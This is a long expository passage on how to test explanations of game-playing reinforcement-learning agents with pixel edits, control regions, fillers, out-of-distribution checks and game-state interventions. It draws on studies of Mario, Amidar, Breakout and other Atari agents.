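Philosophers call the case of the two Goombas overdetermination, and it is a standard objection to the but-for test. By that test, neither Goomba caused the jump, although together they clearly did. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* counts both events as causes in such cases. Under a definition from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, the pair is the cause and each Goomba is part of it. The choice of definition matters little for someone testing an agent because the experiment is the same.

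A related case, preemption, is more of a problem for image edits. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application fails because of her gender before anyone checks her credit, which would also have ruled her out. Halpern's definition handles this by holding some facts at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. If we change Alice's gender but hold fixed that no credit check went against her, she gets the loan, so her gender was a cause. Better credit alone would not have got her the loan.

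The Mario agent could have a similar structure. Its network might respond only to the nearest enemy, so that the far Goomba has no influence until the near one is gone. The four actions would be the same as in the table, but only the near Goomba would have caused the jump. We cannot distinguish this from overdetermination by editing images alone. We would have to erase the near Goomba while keeping the network's internal response to the far one at its original value, and see whether Mario still jumps.

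Wang and Lu carry out a related intervention on image classifiers. They run the classifier on two matched images, one with a visual cue and one without, then copy the internal values at the cue's location from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. This undoes most of the cue's effect on the output in early layers, but often not in later ones, because the cue's influence has spread to other locations. An experimenter who wanted to hold the response to the far Goomba fixed would therefore have to find out where in the network that response is.

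### Comparing the marked region with a control

The count of excess flips pairs each marked region with an equally large control region in the same frame. Suppose that someone runs it on 200 states, with these invented results:

| | Control flips the action | Control does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marked region flips the action** | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| **Marked region does not** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
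| **Total** | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The flip rate is 60 per cent for the marked regions and 25 per cent for the controls, a difference of 35 points. Because both edits use the same states, the uncertainty depends on the states where only one of them flips the action. With b = 80, c = 10 and n = 200, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = 0.35 \pm 0.079$$

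or about 27 to 43 points. This is good evidence that the marked regions matter more than the controls. The formula assumes that the states are independent, however, and neighbouring frames of a game are not. If the 200 states were 20 groups of ten nearly identical frames, the interval would be about three times as wide, from roughly 10 to 60 points. Choosing frames that are far apart in the game would largely avoid this.

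The 40 states where both edits change the action are weak evidence about the marked object. The agent may have been close to a tie between actions in those states, or it may react to any patch of filler, perhaps because the edited image is unlike those it was trained on. The object could still matter in some of these states, and the changes in action probabilities would help to show which ones. In the 70 states where neither edit changes the action, the marked object may be irrelevant, or it may be one of several objects that are each enough to produce the action. Only erasing objects together can distinguish these two cases.

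The choice of control can change the result. If the filler is sky-coloured, editing a control region of plain sky can never flip the action, so the marked regions would look more important than they are. The control should therefore match the marked region in total pixel change as well as in size. If the plant covers 400 pixels that differ from the filler by an average of 100 brightness levels, a bush with a similar size and difference would be a fair control. Distance from Mario probably matters too, since an edit beside him is more likely to affect the agent than one in a far corner. Averaging over several controls per state would make the result less dependent on any one choice.

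When Pawar and colleagues replaced the risky passage that a model ranked first with a strongly contrasting one, the model's risk score changed in about 71 per cent of trials. As a control, they replaced the passage with another expression of the same kind of risk, and the score still changed in 31 per cent. A good part of the 71 per cent may therefore have come from the change of wording.

Recent protocols for explaining language-model agents include similar comparisons. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test whether a model can repair another agent's failed task by replacing one of its actions. They restore the situation just before that action, substitute the new one and let the agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the original action, as a placebo, and subtract the placebo's success rate from the repair's. Otherwise, the repair's measured effect would include tasks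 that the agent would have completed anyway on a second attempt. The equivalent in the Mario test would be to run a frame through the whole editing program without erasing anything, to check whether resizing or saving the image is enough to change the action.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should edit that history and rerun the agent from the same saved state. One edit they propose is to substitute a placebo history of equal length with inert content, much like erasing an equally large unmarked region. They have not yet applied the full standard.

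*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) ran a control large enough to estimate an error rate. The experimenters copied a language model's internal values into one run from another in which the agent or its goal was in a different place. When they copied all layers, the model's chosen action always changed. In the control, where the best action should have stayed the same, the model's choice stayed the same in all 144 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate of unwanted changes is probably below about 2 per cent. By the same calculation, the single unchanged action in VisionMask's published examples is compatible with a rate of up to 95 per cent.

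## What if the agent has never met the edited state?

Painting sky over a Piranha Plant removes the plant, but it may also produce a picture unlike anything the agent received in training. If Mario then jumps right, the cause could be either the missing plant or the unfamiliar picture. Painting over control regions of equal size separates these two effects on average over many frames, but it can't show which one caused the action in a single frame.

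### Outputs that training never corrected

The Mario agent's network outputs seven action probabilities for any image, but training used rewards to correct its responses only on the frames it received.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example. Suppose someone trains a language model to judge the sentiment of single words, then tests how much each word matters by replacing it with a special mask token. Every importance score uses the model's output for that token, but the token never appeared in the training data, so the output depends mostly on the model's starting weights and the settings its designers chose.

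Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs can reduce a network's accuracy. The standard image classifier ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.68 per cent of ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New copies of the network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels evidently held most of the necessary information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures. The comparison doesn't exactly separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of lost information, because the new networks may use different details than the original did.

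Erasing a 400-pixel plant changes less than 1 per cent of a Mario frame, so this result applies more to VisionMask's masked states, where filler can cover nine-tenths of the screen. The Mario agent nearly always kept its original action in those masked states, but encoding could explain that.

Hase and colleagues argue that if replacing part of a frozen network's input changes its output, the replacement caused the change, even when the edited input is unfamiliar. Asking what the network would have done if that input had been familiar means asking about a different network. They object to unfamiliar inputs for another reason. People expect an explanation to show what a model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs it partly shows the effects of random initialisation instead.

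One way to test whether agents learned their response to an edited frame is to train five Mario agents from different random starting weights, find frames where all five go left, and erase the plant. If all five then jump right, they probably learned this response from the game. If they choose different actions, the response is largely an accident. Agreement would be better evidence about the training procedure than about any one agent, though, since an agent can learn a habit that the other four don't share.

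### Reachable, unreachable and not a state at all

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by whether and how an agent can reach them. On-policy states are those the trained agent visits, with more than some small probability, when it follows its own policy from the start. Off-policy states are ones it doesn't visit but another policy could reach. Unreachable states are valid states of the game that no policy can reach from the start. In their grid example, the agent must move one column to the right at every step, so it can never reach the upper left corner, although an agent placed there could still walk to the goal.

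A reachable state may still be unfamiliar to the agent, such as a late level that a better player would reach. But the agent may have met many off-policy states during training, because it explored and its early policies behaved differently from its final one.

An edited image may not belong to any of these groups. Witty and colleagues count only states for which the rules define what happens next, which excludes random pixels. A pixel edit changes the picture but not the game state, so there may be no game state that would produce the edited picture.

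### The Amidar experiments

Witty and colleagues tested agents on *Amidar*, a game similar to *Pac-Man*. The player moves along the lines of a grid and scores by covering each of 88 line segments for the first time, while five enemies patrol the same lines. Every game starts in the same position, and the enemies follow a fixed timetable. The researchers built their own version, Intervenidar, so that they could change the game state and have the program draw the resulting screen.

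For off-policy states, they let the agent take over from human players or other trained agents, or continue after 10 or 20 random moves. For unreachable states, they changed the board before play began by removing one to four enemies, moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, adding a line segment, filling in one to four segments, or starting the player somewhere else.

The worst results came from filled segments and new starting positions. The agent mostly stood still and often covered no segments before the game ended. In one example, filling one segment cut its reward by an order of magnitude, even though the filled segment put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. These boards were not too hard to learn, since agents trained on boards with filled segments earned 77 per cent of the original agent's normal reward, and agents trained with random starts earned 90 per cent.

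The agent's value estimates were also wrong in off-policy and unreachable states, where they always overestimated the reward it would collect. In normal play, their errors were small and scattered around zero. More varied training helped most. An agent that began every training game with 50 random moves collected almost twice as much reward as the original agent in the unreachable states.

The program drew these pictures as it draws any other frame, so they contained no filler. Replacing a plant with a flawless background therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible response. The two changes to enemies did less harm than the filled segments, though, which is mildly reassuring for tests that erase enemies. The experiments also measured reward over whole games, not single actions, and an agent that always starts from the same position may be unusually brittle.

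### Which of the published edits could occur in play?

The edits that Zuo and colleagues published range from everyday scenes to pictures that the game could never draw.

| Edit | Could the picture occur? |
|---|---|
| Mario: plant erased, pipe kept | Yes, plants withdraw into their pipes |
| Enduro: approaching car erased | Yes, the road is sometimes empty |
| Seaquest: shark or diver erased | Yes |
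| Seaquest: half the oxygen gauge erased at the surface | Yes as a single frame, while the tank refills |
| Mario: brick wall or platform erased | Not in that level, though it would look natural |
| Mario: top section of a pipe erased | Probably not, since the game's pipes end in a rim |
| Enduro: most of the track erased | No |

The plant, car and shark edits are the most trustworthy, as long as the filler matches what is behind the object. Sky colour works for a plant in front of open sky, but not for one in front of a hill.

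The level without its wall is harder to judge. It never appears in the game, but it resembles stretches of other levels, so an agent with a general idea of walls and gaps should cope, while one that had memorised the level might not. The agent switched to an accelerated jump, which suits the next gap, and this is some evidence that it has the general idea. Erasing the track is the weakest of these tests, because the car in *Enduro* is always on a road.

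### How an edit creates false motion

The Mario agent can detect motion only from differences between its four frames. Suppose that one filter in its first layer subtracts the previous frame from the latest one:

$$h[x] = I_t[x] - I_{t-1}[x]$$

A motionless plant of brightness 200 in front of sky of brightness 120 gives a filter output of h = 0. If the experimenter erases the plant from the latest frame only, h becomes 120 − 200 = −80, the same output as if the plant had just dropped into its pipe. If the agent has learned to jump at that moment, it would also jump in the test, and the experimenter would mistake the jump for its response to a pipe with no plant.

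Erasing the same area from every frame avoids this but, as mentioned earlier, can leave strips of a moving object. Here a car four pixels wide moves right by two pixels per frame, and the experimenter erases columns 16 to 19 throughout:

| Frame | Columns the car occupies | Columns left after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Three frames ago | 10–13 | 10–13 |
| Two frames ago | 12–15 | 12–15 |
| Previous frame | 14–17 | 14–15 |
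| Latest frame | 16–19 | none |

The edited frames show a car that moves right, loses half its width and vanishes. Pipes and walls cause the same problem whenever the screen scrolls, because they slide left as Mario runs.

Editing the oxygen gauge creates a subtler version of the problem. When the submarine surfaces with half a tank, the gauge grows as the tank refills, whereas erasing half of a full gauge in all four frames produces one that stays at half. The real growth over four frames may be too small to show, so this may not matter, but nobody can tell without checking the recordings.

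A simple check is to run each test twice, once erasing the object from only the latest frame and once tracking its outline to erase the object from all four. If the agent acts differently in the two versions, it is responding to motion, and only the second version tests the effect of the object's absence.

### What the filler does to the scores

Besides the insertion and deletion scores given earlier, the comparison of four fillers on Mario by Zuo and colleagues covers three other measures. These are the full results in per cent, with lower values better for deletion and instability:

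| Filler | Same action | Insertion | Deletion | Instability | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 97.8 | 67.5 | 20.4 | 62.6 | 62.3 |
| Black | 95.9 | 51.7 | 16.8 | 54.4 | 28.5 |
| Average colour | 97.6 | 54.5 | 18.2 | 92.6 | 45.5 |
| Blur | 94.4 | 56.9 | 25.0 | 99.6 | 56.6 |

They don't state whether they trained a new explainer for each filler, but the sparseness figures differ between rows, which implies that they did. Sparseness depends only on the mask, and the explainer produces its mask from the unedited frame, so a single explainer would have had the same sparseness in every row. It is less certain that they scored each mask with its own filler, though the training formula and the scoring procedure use the same symbol for the filler, which suggests that they did.

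If they did, each row changes both the mask and the test. Insertion starts from a screen of only filler, and deletion ends with one. Suppose the agent gives the original action a probability of 0.30 on an empty sky and 0.10 on a black screen. Both scores would tend to be higher with sky as the filler than with black, however good the mask is. The table partly fits this, since black has the lowest insertion and deletion scores.

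Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score roughly cancels this effect. The difference is 47.1 for the background colour, 36.3 for the average colour, 34.9 for black and 31.9 for the blur. The background colour still leads by almost 11 points, so its advantage probably isn't just a higher starting level. A proper comparison would score each of the four explainers with each of the four fillers. Zuo and colleagues appear to report only the four matching pairs of these sixteen.

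The scores in the "same action" column are too close to rank the fillers. The standard version of VisionMask scores 97.8 here and 95.9 in the main results, and most of the differences between fillers are no larger than that 1.9-point gap.

Painting over something with the background colour can change the situation Mario faces, even when the score is good. Although sky painted over a plant simply hides it, sky painted over the ground looks like a pit, which kills Mario if he falls in. The control edit that erased the ground behind him may therefore have added a danger, though one he had already passed.

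### Fillers that push towards one answer

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that as they blacked out more squares of each photograph, the ResNet-50 classifier became less accurate and its answers drifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The answers changed quickly even when they blacked out the least relevant squares first, and once a quarter of the image was gone, the answers were mostly unrelated to the photograph.

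Jain and colleagues then ran what amounts to a flip test on ResNet-50. They ranked the regions of each image in four ways: at random, and with LIME explanations of ResNet-50 itself, of a copy trained from a different seed, and of a network with another architecture. When they blacked out the top-ranked regions, ResNet-50's answers flipped at about the same rate for all four rankings. In the earlier count of excess flips, this corresponds to controls that change the action almost as often as the marked objects do.

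The bias has a standard measure, which Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, write as a divergence between two sets of answer frequencies. For an agent it would be

$$\text{Bias} = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

where p(a) is the share of ordinary frames in which the agent chooses action a, and q(a) is the share after someone erases random patches. Suppose Mario jumps right in 50 per cent of ordinary frames, runs right in 30 and goes left in 20. If the shares after erasing are 80, 10 and 10, the bias is 0.20. A bias of zero would mean that the erasures leave the overall mix of actions unchanged, although individual actions could still flip.

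The published Mario edits hint at such a bias. Erasing a Goomba, the top of a pipe and a platform each changed some kind of jump to the right into a plain jump. Zuo and colleagues attribute these results to the objects, but a filler that makes this agent favour a plain jump would produce them too, and would explain why Mario stops moving right when his path gets easier. Three edits, two of them to the same frame, are far too few to tell which explanation is right. Erasing random patches of scenery in a few hundred frames where Mario jumps right would show how often a plain jump results.

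### True to the model or true to the data?

Some researchers think that explanations should avoid impossible inputs altogether, while others think that impossible inputs are needed to find out what a model computes. The dispute is clearest for Shapley values, which need a rule for the model's output when only some features, S, are known. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two rules:

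$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(S)], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid S]$$

The interventional rule fixes the known features and fills in the others whether or not the combination makes sense. The observational rule fills in the unknown features with values that normally occur alongside the known ones.

Suppose an agent ignores pipes and goes left with probability 0.46 if it sees a plant and 0.10 otherwise. In the game, every plant grows from a pipe. If we erase the pipe and leave the plant in midair, the probability stays at 0.46, so the interventional rule gives the pipe no credit. Under the observational rule, if there is no pipe, there is no plant either, so the probability falls to 0.10 and the pipe gets credit even though the agent ignores it.

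Chen and colleagues show the same thing with health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input. Interventional Shapley values gave it no importance, but observational ones gave it some because it correlates with the inputs. Critics of interventional values object that they require evaluating the model on "impossible data points".

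Chen and colleagues think the right rule depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what to change so that the bank's model will accept them. In a simulation with real loan data, changing the features that interventional values ranked highest lowered the predicted risk much faster. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to understand the biology rather than a particular model. In a simulated response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. Chen and colleagues think being true to the model is best for most explanations of models. However, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls the debate ongoing, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes it as a controversy.

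Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer, fitted a linear model and removed the twelve uninformative features first. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features began to go. The original model's accuracy fell because it used the twelve features. All 16 contain the same large random disturbance, and the model uses the uninformative ones to subtract it from the informative ones. Hooker and colleagues conclude that testing without retraining is misleading, but it correctly showed that this model relied on the twelve features. Retraining correctly showed that the answer could be predicted just as well without them.

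A learned mask is supposed to explain one frozen agent, which is a reason to prefer explanations that are true to the model. Sometimes only an impossible state can separate the effects of features that always occur together. In *Amidar*, the enemies' positions depend only on the time since the start, so an agent could avoid them by watching them or by following a memorised route. Moving one enemy off its timetable shows which it does. In *Seaquest*, the oxygen tank refills only at the surface. Testing whether the agent waits there because of the gauge or because of its position would require showing it a refilling gauge under water.

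Impossible states are much worse than possible ones for predicting what an agent will do in play. They are easier to interpret when the action stays the same than when it changes. If Mario still moves left from a hovering plant, he evidently didn't need the pipe, and the strangeness of the picture didn't change his action. The exception is when the filler itself makes him move left, which the bias measure would reveal.

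### Changing the agent, or correcting its output

Developers can make edited inputs familiar to an agent by including them in training. Hase and colleagues trained text classifiers on both ordinary inputs and copies with most of the words removed. This raised accuracy on such copies by up to 22.9 percentage points and lowered it on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points. Jain and colleagues got a similar benefit for ResNet-50 by blacking out half of each training image. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) already trains agents partly on masked frames, though to help them cope with new surroundings rather than to explain their behavior. Because this kind of training produces a new agent, developers can plan for it in advance but can't use it to explain an agent that already exists.

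Vision transformers allow a neater solution because they process an image as a set of patches, so an experimenter can leave some out without any filler. Jain and colleagues found that this largely removed the bias. The method isn't available for convolutional networks, including those in the VizDoom and highway agents that Zuo and colleagues trained, because they need a complete image.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model frozen and correct its output. Their method, MCal, multiplies the logits z by a matrix W and adds a vector b, both fitted so that the corrected output on a damaged input matches the model's original output on the intact one. For Mario's seven actions, W and b would contain only 56 numbers in total. In their motivating example, a classifier detects a brain tumour in the intact scan but labels the scan "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of it, even though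 the tumour is still visible. They report that MCal often matches or beats more computationally demanding remedies on medical data.

MCal is awkward for counterfactual tests because it trains the corrected model to keep its answer after a removal, while the test is meant to find removals that change the answer. Fitting MCal only on patches that the mask leaves unmarked would reduce this conflict. Even then, a changed answer would describe the agent with the correction, and the agent plays without it.

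### Better fillers, several fillers and novelty checks

Inpainting replaces the erased region with realistic content, usually from a generative model. In *GANMEX* (2020), generated fills led to better scores than zero-valued ones under RemOve-And-Retrain (ROAR). This is limited support for inpainting because ROAR tests retrained networks rather than the original one, as *GANMEX* acknowledges, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are.

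Realistic replacement content can also add new evidence. When Hase and colleagues averaged a classifier's output over plausible replacement words, its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best method. They take this as a sign that the inputs were less familiar, but a plausible word can also change what a sentence means. Similarly, an inpainting model for Mario might replace the plant with a Goomba.

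Games offer a simpler option. Their objects move over a background that the program draws separately, so another frame often shows what is behind the plant. Copying those pixels gives exactly what the game would have drawn, as long as the experimenter aligns the frames. Zuo and colleagues do something similar in *Seaquest* with their stored picture of empty sea. Copying doesn't work for walls and platforms, because no frame shows what is behind them.

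Using several fillers takes little extra work and can expose a bad one. Suppose Mario jumps right when sky, a blur or copied background replaces the plant, but makes a plain jump when black does. The first three results support each other, and the fourth suggests that the agent is reacting to the black itself. If every filler gave a different action, the experimenter should report no result for that frame. Jain and colleagues found this kind of disagreement when they made LIME explanations of ResNet-50 with eight filler colours. Any two colours agreed on the important regions barely more often than random explanations would. Many studies of agents still use a single filler. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, adapts the Gaussian blur of Greydanus and colleagues.

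Agreement between fillers is weaker evidence than disagreement, since all of them might leave a patch with visible edges. A novelty detector could help by measuring how unusual the edited state is. Let φ(s) be the activity of the agent's last hidden layer and D the set of recorded training states:

$$d(s') = \min_{s \in D} \lVert \varphi(s') - \varphi(s) \rVert$$

The experimenter would compare this distance with the distances for, say, 1,000 ordinary frames that are not in D. If only 12 of them are further from D than the edited state, it is among the strangest 1.2 per cent and the flip deserves little weight. Raw pixels would be a poor basis for the distance, because erasing a small plant hardly changes the total distance across the frame.

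The Amidar results give some support to this idea. Witty and colleagues measured distances in the last layer and found that agents did worst in the states furthest from their training data, including those with filled segments and new starting positions. They didn't test this on pixel edits. But the agent computes its action from the last layer, so an edited state very close to a familiar one there will usually get the same action.

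An edited frame could still produce activity close to that of the wrong recorded frame. If sky-coloured filler over the ground produces nearly the same activity as a real pit, the detector will not flag the edit, and Mario will jump over a pit that the experimenter created by accident. The detector should therefore also display the nearest recorded frame, so that a person can check whether it shows the intended scene.

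## Do the tests reveal what the agent has learned?

If erasing one Piranha Plant stops Mario from going left, the agent may have learned to avoid enemies, but several other habits would produce the same change. The agent may back away from plants but still run into Goombas. It may have learned only that this particular pipe is dangerous when something sticks out of it. Or it may use the plant as a landmark for a spot where going left happened to earn reward in training. One edited frame can't distinguish these habits, because they differ in what the agent would do at other pipes, with other enemies and over the next few seconds.

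### Editing the picture or editing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, set out the main critique of inferring learned behaviour from saliency maps. They start from a causal diagram in which a drawing function F turns the simulator's game state g into pixels. The network f turns the pixels into logits, the logits determine an action, and the actions over many frames make up what an observer calls behaviour. The observer reasons back from the saliency map and the behaviour to what the network must have learned.

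Saliency methods interfere with this chain at the pixels. If E is the edit, the two ways of testing an agent are

$$\text{pixel edit: } f(E(F(g))) \qquad \text{game-state intervention: } f(F(g'))$$

In a game-state intervention, the experimenter changes g to g′ and the game draws the picture itself, as in the *Amidar* experiments of Witty and colleagues. Atrey and colleagues note that changing pixels does not guarantee a change in any concept that a person would use to describe the scene, such as "enemy close ahead". They sort interventions accordingly:

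| Intervention | Pixels change | Game state changes | Concept of interest changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | yes | no | no | noise too faint for a person to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | yes | yes | no | mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | yes | yes | yes | moving the player somewhere else |

The term "fat-hand" comes from research on causation and describes an experimenter who reaches for one thing and knocks over others. For example, moving Mario back to test whether his distance from the plant matters would also change his distance from the next gap. A semantics-preserving test would move Mario, the pipe and the plant together to another part of the level. The plant would still be close ahead of him, so an agent that has learned about plants should still go left.

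Erasing the plant from the image tests whether the plant's pixels matter in this frame. This edit doesn't fit any of these rows, because the game state stays the same but the picture no longer shows a plant. Moving the whole scene tests whether the agent responds to "plant close ahead" in general.

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found that 11 used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. All 46 claims described the highlighted regions as the agent's focus, 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour, and only three were accompanied by a further experiment.

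Some of the claims were impossible to refute, such as the claim that a *Seaquest* agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Researchers could count how often the agent fires at divers, but that wouldn't show whether it mistakes them for enemies.

These three experiments are better examples of how to test what an agent has learned. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet right beside it. The agent went past without collecting the pellet. They also turned a triangular formation of ships in *Space Invaders* upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a *Seaquest* agent did not understand the need to surface when its oxygen was low. They let the agent play several games, and it died mostly from suffocation,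 not from collisions.

The same count would help interpret VisionMask's edits to the oxygen gauge. Counting how often Zuo and colleagues' own *Seaquest* agent suffocates would show whether its response to the gauge amounts to managing its oxygen.

Atrey and colleagues recommend a template for making claims testable: a set of concepts X is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a representation R, which results in a behaviour B. For Mario, X could be the Piranha Plant, R the ability to tell whether a plant is out of its pipe, and B waiting until it withdraws. This claim predicts that Mario also waits at other pipes and sets off once the plant is gone, so it is false if he waits at only one pipe.

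### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues tested three such claims in ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose state an experimenter can change directly. *ToyBox* (2018) presents the first version as a tool for checking whether agents meet stated requirements. *Toybox* (2019) argues that researchers who cannot intervene on the environment can reason only from observations of the agent's behaviour.

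The agents were convolutional networks trained with A2C, a standard algorithm that learns action probabilities and a value estimate together. For each altered game, Atrey and colleagues made three kinds of saliency map. Jacobian maps use gradients, and perturbation maps use the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. Object saliency maps measure how much the network's output changes when a whole object is hidden.

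In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a popular account, trained agents dig a tunnel through the bricks and then aim the ball into it. Saliency maps seem to confirm this, because they highlight the tunnel once it has formed. If the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, the highlighted area should follow the tunnel when the whole brick pattern moves sideways.

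Atrey and colleagues found that the tunnel became less salient when they moved the bricks to the left and more salient when they moved them to the right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. They conclude that the tunnel's saliency depends heavily on its location, and that an area becoming salient when a tunnel forms is not enough evidence that the tunnel causes the saliency.

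However, the experiment measured the saliency of the tunnel, not where the ball went. An agent could aim at tunnels on both sides of the screen and still react more strongly to a blur on the right, perhaps because it has less preference for one action over another there. A direct test of aiming would let the agent play on from the shifted boards and count the balls that enter the tunnel. The existing result is a good reason to distrust the inference from the saliency map, but it doesn't establish that the agent never aims at tunnels.

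### Changing the score in Amidar

In *Amidar*, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The agent might use the score as a guide to where it is on its route, since the game is deterministic and a given score tends to occur at the same point each time. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps
- changing it to a random number between 1 and 200 at similar intervals
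- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

For each alteration, they averaged the first 1,000 steps of 50 runs. All four changed the agent's total reward, typically because the agent died early, and the resets and random numbers clearly hurt its play. Yet the saliency of the score changed over time in nearly the same way as in the unaltered game. With object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 for the fixed score to 0.274 for the resets.

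Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of these correlations are statistically insignificant, but in their appendix only one, 0.041, is insignificant. The correlations are still weak, since even 0.274 accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation. Part of the correlation may also be an artefact, because they set saliency to zero for the remaining steps whenever the agent died.

Altering the score changed how the agent played, so the maps correctly indicated that the score was important. But they could not show how the agent used it. A flip test would have the same limit. If erasing the score changed the action, the agent could be looking up its next move from the score, or it could merely be disrupted by strange digits.

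### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues watched the maps and thought that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoid them. The researchers recorded each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies nearer or farther away and measured their saliency again.

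They found no substantial relationship with object saliency. The correlations in ordinary play were inconsistent, with −0.275 for one enemy (nearer meant more salient) and 0.119 for another. After the interventions, all five correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039. The ordinary-play figure of −0.298 for the second of the five enemies is probably a misprint for −0.0298, because a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames would be highly significant, but the listed p-value is 0.35.

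In the blur maps from ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer, with correlations from −0.191 to −0.320, all highly significant. When the experimenters moved the enemies, only one significant correlation remained, at −0.126. Atrey and colleagues summarise this result, too, as a lack of correlation. Recordings of ordinary play alone would therefore have given modest support for the hypothesis, most of which disappeared under intervention. The intervention could have missed a weak effect, because the p-values imply that the second enemy had only a little over 100 altered positions.

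This experiment did not measure avoidance either. Distance is a crude measure of danger, since an enemy two lines away and approaching may be a greater threat than a closer one that is moving away. Testing the full claim would require putting an enemy in the agent's path and recording whether the agent turns away.

### Does the critique apply to learned masks?

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring hypotheses about an agent but not for explaining its behaviour. They did not test masks from a trained explainer, so applying this conclusion to VisionMask is an inference.

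The inference is fairly safe for the erasing step, because object saliency paints over the object with the background colour, which is almost what Zuo and colleagues do when they erase a car. The main difference is that they record whether the action flips instead of how much the output changes. If the size of the change reveals little about how an *Amidar* agent uses its score, a flip is unlikely to reveal more.

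The results for the older maps may not carry over to learned masks, which could do better or worse. VisionMask's separate mask for "turn back" might track approaching enemies better than the older maps do. But computing those maps involves querying the agent again for every altered state, while a trained explainer predicts a mask from the picture alone. An explainer that had always marked the score in training might keep marking it however the score changed, even if the agent stopped responding to it. Repeating the three ToyBox studies with learned masks would settle the question for those two agents.

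### What happens in the next frame?

A claim about avoiding plants concerns what Mario does over several seconds, but a pixel edit lasts for one decision. Let T be the game's rule for getting from one game state to the next. If the edited picture makes the agent choose a′ at time t, the game continues with

$$g_{t+1} = T(g_t, a'_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = F(g_{t+1})$$

where x is the next picture. The edit E doesn't appear in either formula. The plant is still in the game state, so the game draws it again. Even if the experimenter erased it from all four frames of the agent's input, the next input contains three frames without a plant followed by one with a plant, as if it had just shot out of the pipe. Atari agents usually choose an action every four frames, which at 60 frames a second makes a flip last a fifteenth of a second. Mario might then simply go left again.

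To observe behaviour, the experimenter needs a rollout, which means letting the agent play on from the altered situation. There are two ways to make the change last:

| Change | What the agent receives | What the plant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the plant from one input | the plant returns at the next step | kill Mario |
| Erase it from every frame | no plant | kill Mario |
| Remove it from the game state | no plant | nothing |

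Hiding the plant and removing it test different things. Suppose Mario normally survives the next ten seconds in 180 of 200 saved situations with a plant ahead. If he survives in only 90 when the plant is invisible but still dangerous, then seeing it helps keep him alive. If he still survives in 180, he must be avoiding it some other way, perhaps by memorised timing. Removing the plant would show whether he still waits when there is no plant.

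Some tests do not need access to the simulator. Atrey and colleagues point out that editing pixels could also produce their *Breakout* boards. They warn that repeated interventions would not work well for agents with an internal memory, because the agent can remember the inputs it received before the change.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduces a tool for making lasting changes to the original Atari games, whose source code is not public. The tool overwrites values in the console's memory, either once when a game starts or at every step. In *Freeway*, for example, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 makes every car black.

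Even a change to the game's memory may not last. *Pong* stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, 21 and 50. Overwriting cell 21 changes how the opponent moves, but the program ignores a new value in cell 50 and replaces it at the next step. Experimenters should therefore check that the intended change is still there several steps into a rollout.

### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

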